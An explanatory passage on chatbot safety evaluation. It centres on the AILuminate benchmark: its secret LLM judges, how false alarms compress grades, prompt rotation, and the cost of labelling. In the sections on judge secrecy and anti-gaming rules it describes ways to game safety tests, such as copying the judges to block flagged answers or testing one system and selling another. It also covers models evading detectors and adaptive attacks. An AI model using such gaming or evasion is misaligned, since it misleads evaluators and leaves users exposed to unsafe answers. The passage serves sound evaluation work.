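AILuminate, a benchmark of chatbot safety, uses several of these methods. The nonprofit MLCommons developed version 1.0 with volunteers from companies and universities (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). The benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Developers can practise on one set of 12,000 prompts, while MLCommons keeps another 12,000 confidential for the official test. MLCommons has also prepared reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to check for overfitting.

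MLCommons uses several language models to judge the answers. Some are safety classifiers that it trained further for this purpose, and others are general models with special instructions. MLCommons keeps the exact models and the rule for combining their judgments secret, because a developer could otherwise build the same judges into its product and block every answer they would flag. The product would then get a perfect score while still giving unsafe answers that the judges miss.

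MLCommons chose its combination of judges mainly to avoid passing unsafe answers, so the judges wrongly flag many safe ones. A system's grade depends on how its rate of flagged answers compares with a reference system's. For example, a system earns Very Good if its rate is at most half the reference's, and Poor if its rate is at least three times the reference's. Ghosh and colleagues say that this comparison largely offsets the false alarms because they affect the reference too.

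But the correction is incomplete. If the judges wrongly flag 5% of safe answers and miss 10% of unsafe ones, the true rate of unsafe answers determines the last four columns of the next table.

| System | Truly unsafe | Flagged | Ratio to reference | Grade | Grade without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | 6.7% | 1 | Good | Good |
| Safer | 1% | 5.9% | 0.87 | Good | Very Good |
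| Less safe | 6% | 10.1% | 1.51 | Fair | Poor |

False alarms make all three systems look more alike. A bundle designed to let few unsafe answers through may therefore block individual answers well but compare models poorly. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the likely range for one system's score can span several grades.

The official and practice prompts come from the same pool, so hiding the official set prevents memorisation but doesn't reveal failures that no prompt in the pool tests for. Version 1.0 tests only single questions, and none of its simulated users is an expert attacker. A fixed list of prompts can miss most of the risk from attacks that adapt to the model's responses. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used such attacks and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

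MLCommons also has rules against gaming its tests. Developers may not tune a system to selectively refuse the tested topics, and the system they advertise must have the same weights, instructions and safety features as the one tested. Violations can lead to a permanent ban. These rules matter because a company could test one system and sell another, and no method of combining the scores would reveal it.

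Secrecy makes the benchmark harder to check. Outsiders can read the assessment standard and a tenth of the practice prompts, but they can't examine the judges for shared errors or measure how often those judges favour one company's style. A developer that keeps its own metrics secret creates the same problem, and it also has an incentive to report good results. Giving independent auditors confidential access would allow some scrutiny without publishing the tests. Developers could also publish each metric's rates of misses and false alarms, which reveal little about how to game it.

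### Recalibrating, rotating and replacing metrics

After training, the developer should label new answers from the trained model and use them to reset each metric's threshold. This restores a detector that the model has evaded, but a detector that has degraded needs to be replaced.

Reserve prompts show whether a test has become too familiar. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 3% of 1,000 old prompts and 5% of 1,000 reserve prompts from the same pool. The difference is 2.3 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The developer should retire the old prompts from selection and final checks. They can still be useful in training, where secrecy no longer matters, but a test that has been used in training can't later become an independent check.

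When a new failure appears, the developer adds examples of it to the labelled set and recalculates the joint misses. Old examples should stay, since a later model may repeat an earlier kind of misconduct. But the proportion of each failure in the set should reflect what current models do and how serious the failure is. Otherwise, many old, easily caught failures will make the bundle look better than it is.

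### The cost of independent metrics

Adding a second judge takes only a new set of instructions, while adding a metric that works differently may take new experts, data or software. Labelling adds to the expense. MLCommons hired two companies to label answers and had three people judge each one. At that rate, labelling 100 failures takes 300 judgements. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of bad answers are missed by all the detectors would take about 9,000 judgements, even if the developer already had 3,000 suitable answers to label.

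This cost is a reason to use fewer metrics and choose them more carefully. In the example with 100 failures, adding C to A catches 14 more failures, while adding B catches 2 more. If all failures are equally serious and both metrics raise the same number of false alarms, C is better value than B as long as it costs less than seven times as much.

Developers can also save the most expensive metric for the end. Suppose cheaper metrics reject 17 of 20 candidates, and human reviewers then read 200 answers from each of the remaining three. The reviewers read 600 answers instead of 4,000, all from models that passed the cheaper metrics, which is where any failures that those metrics all miss will be.
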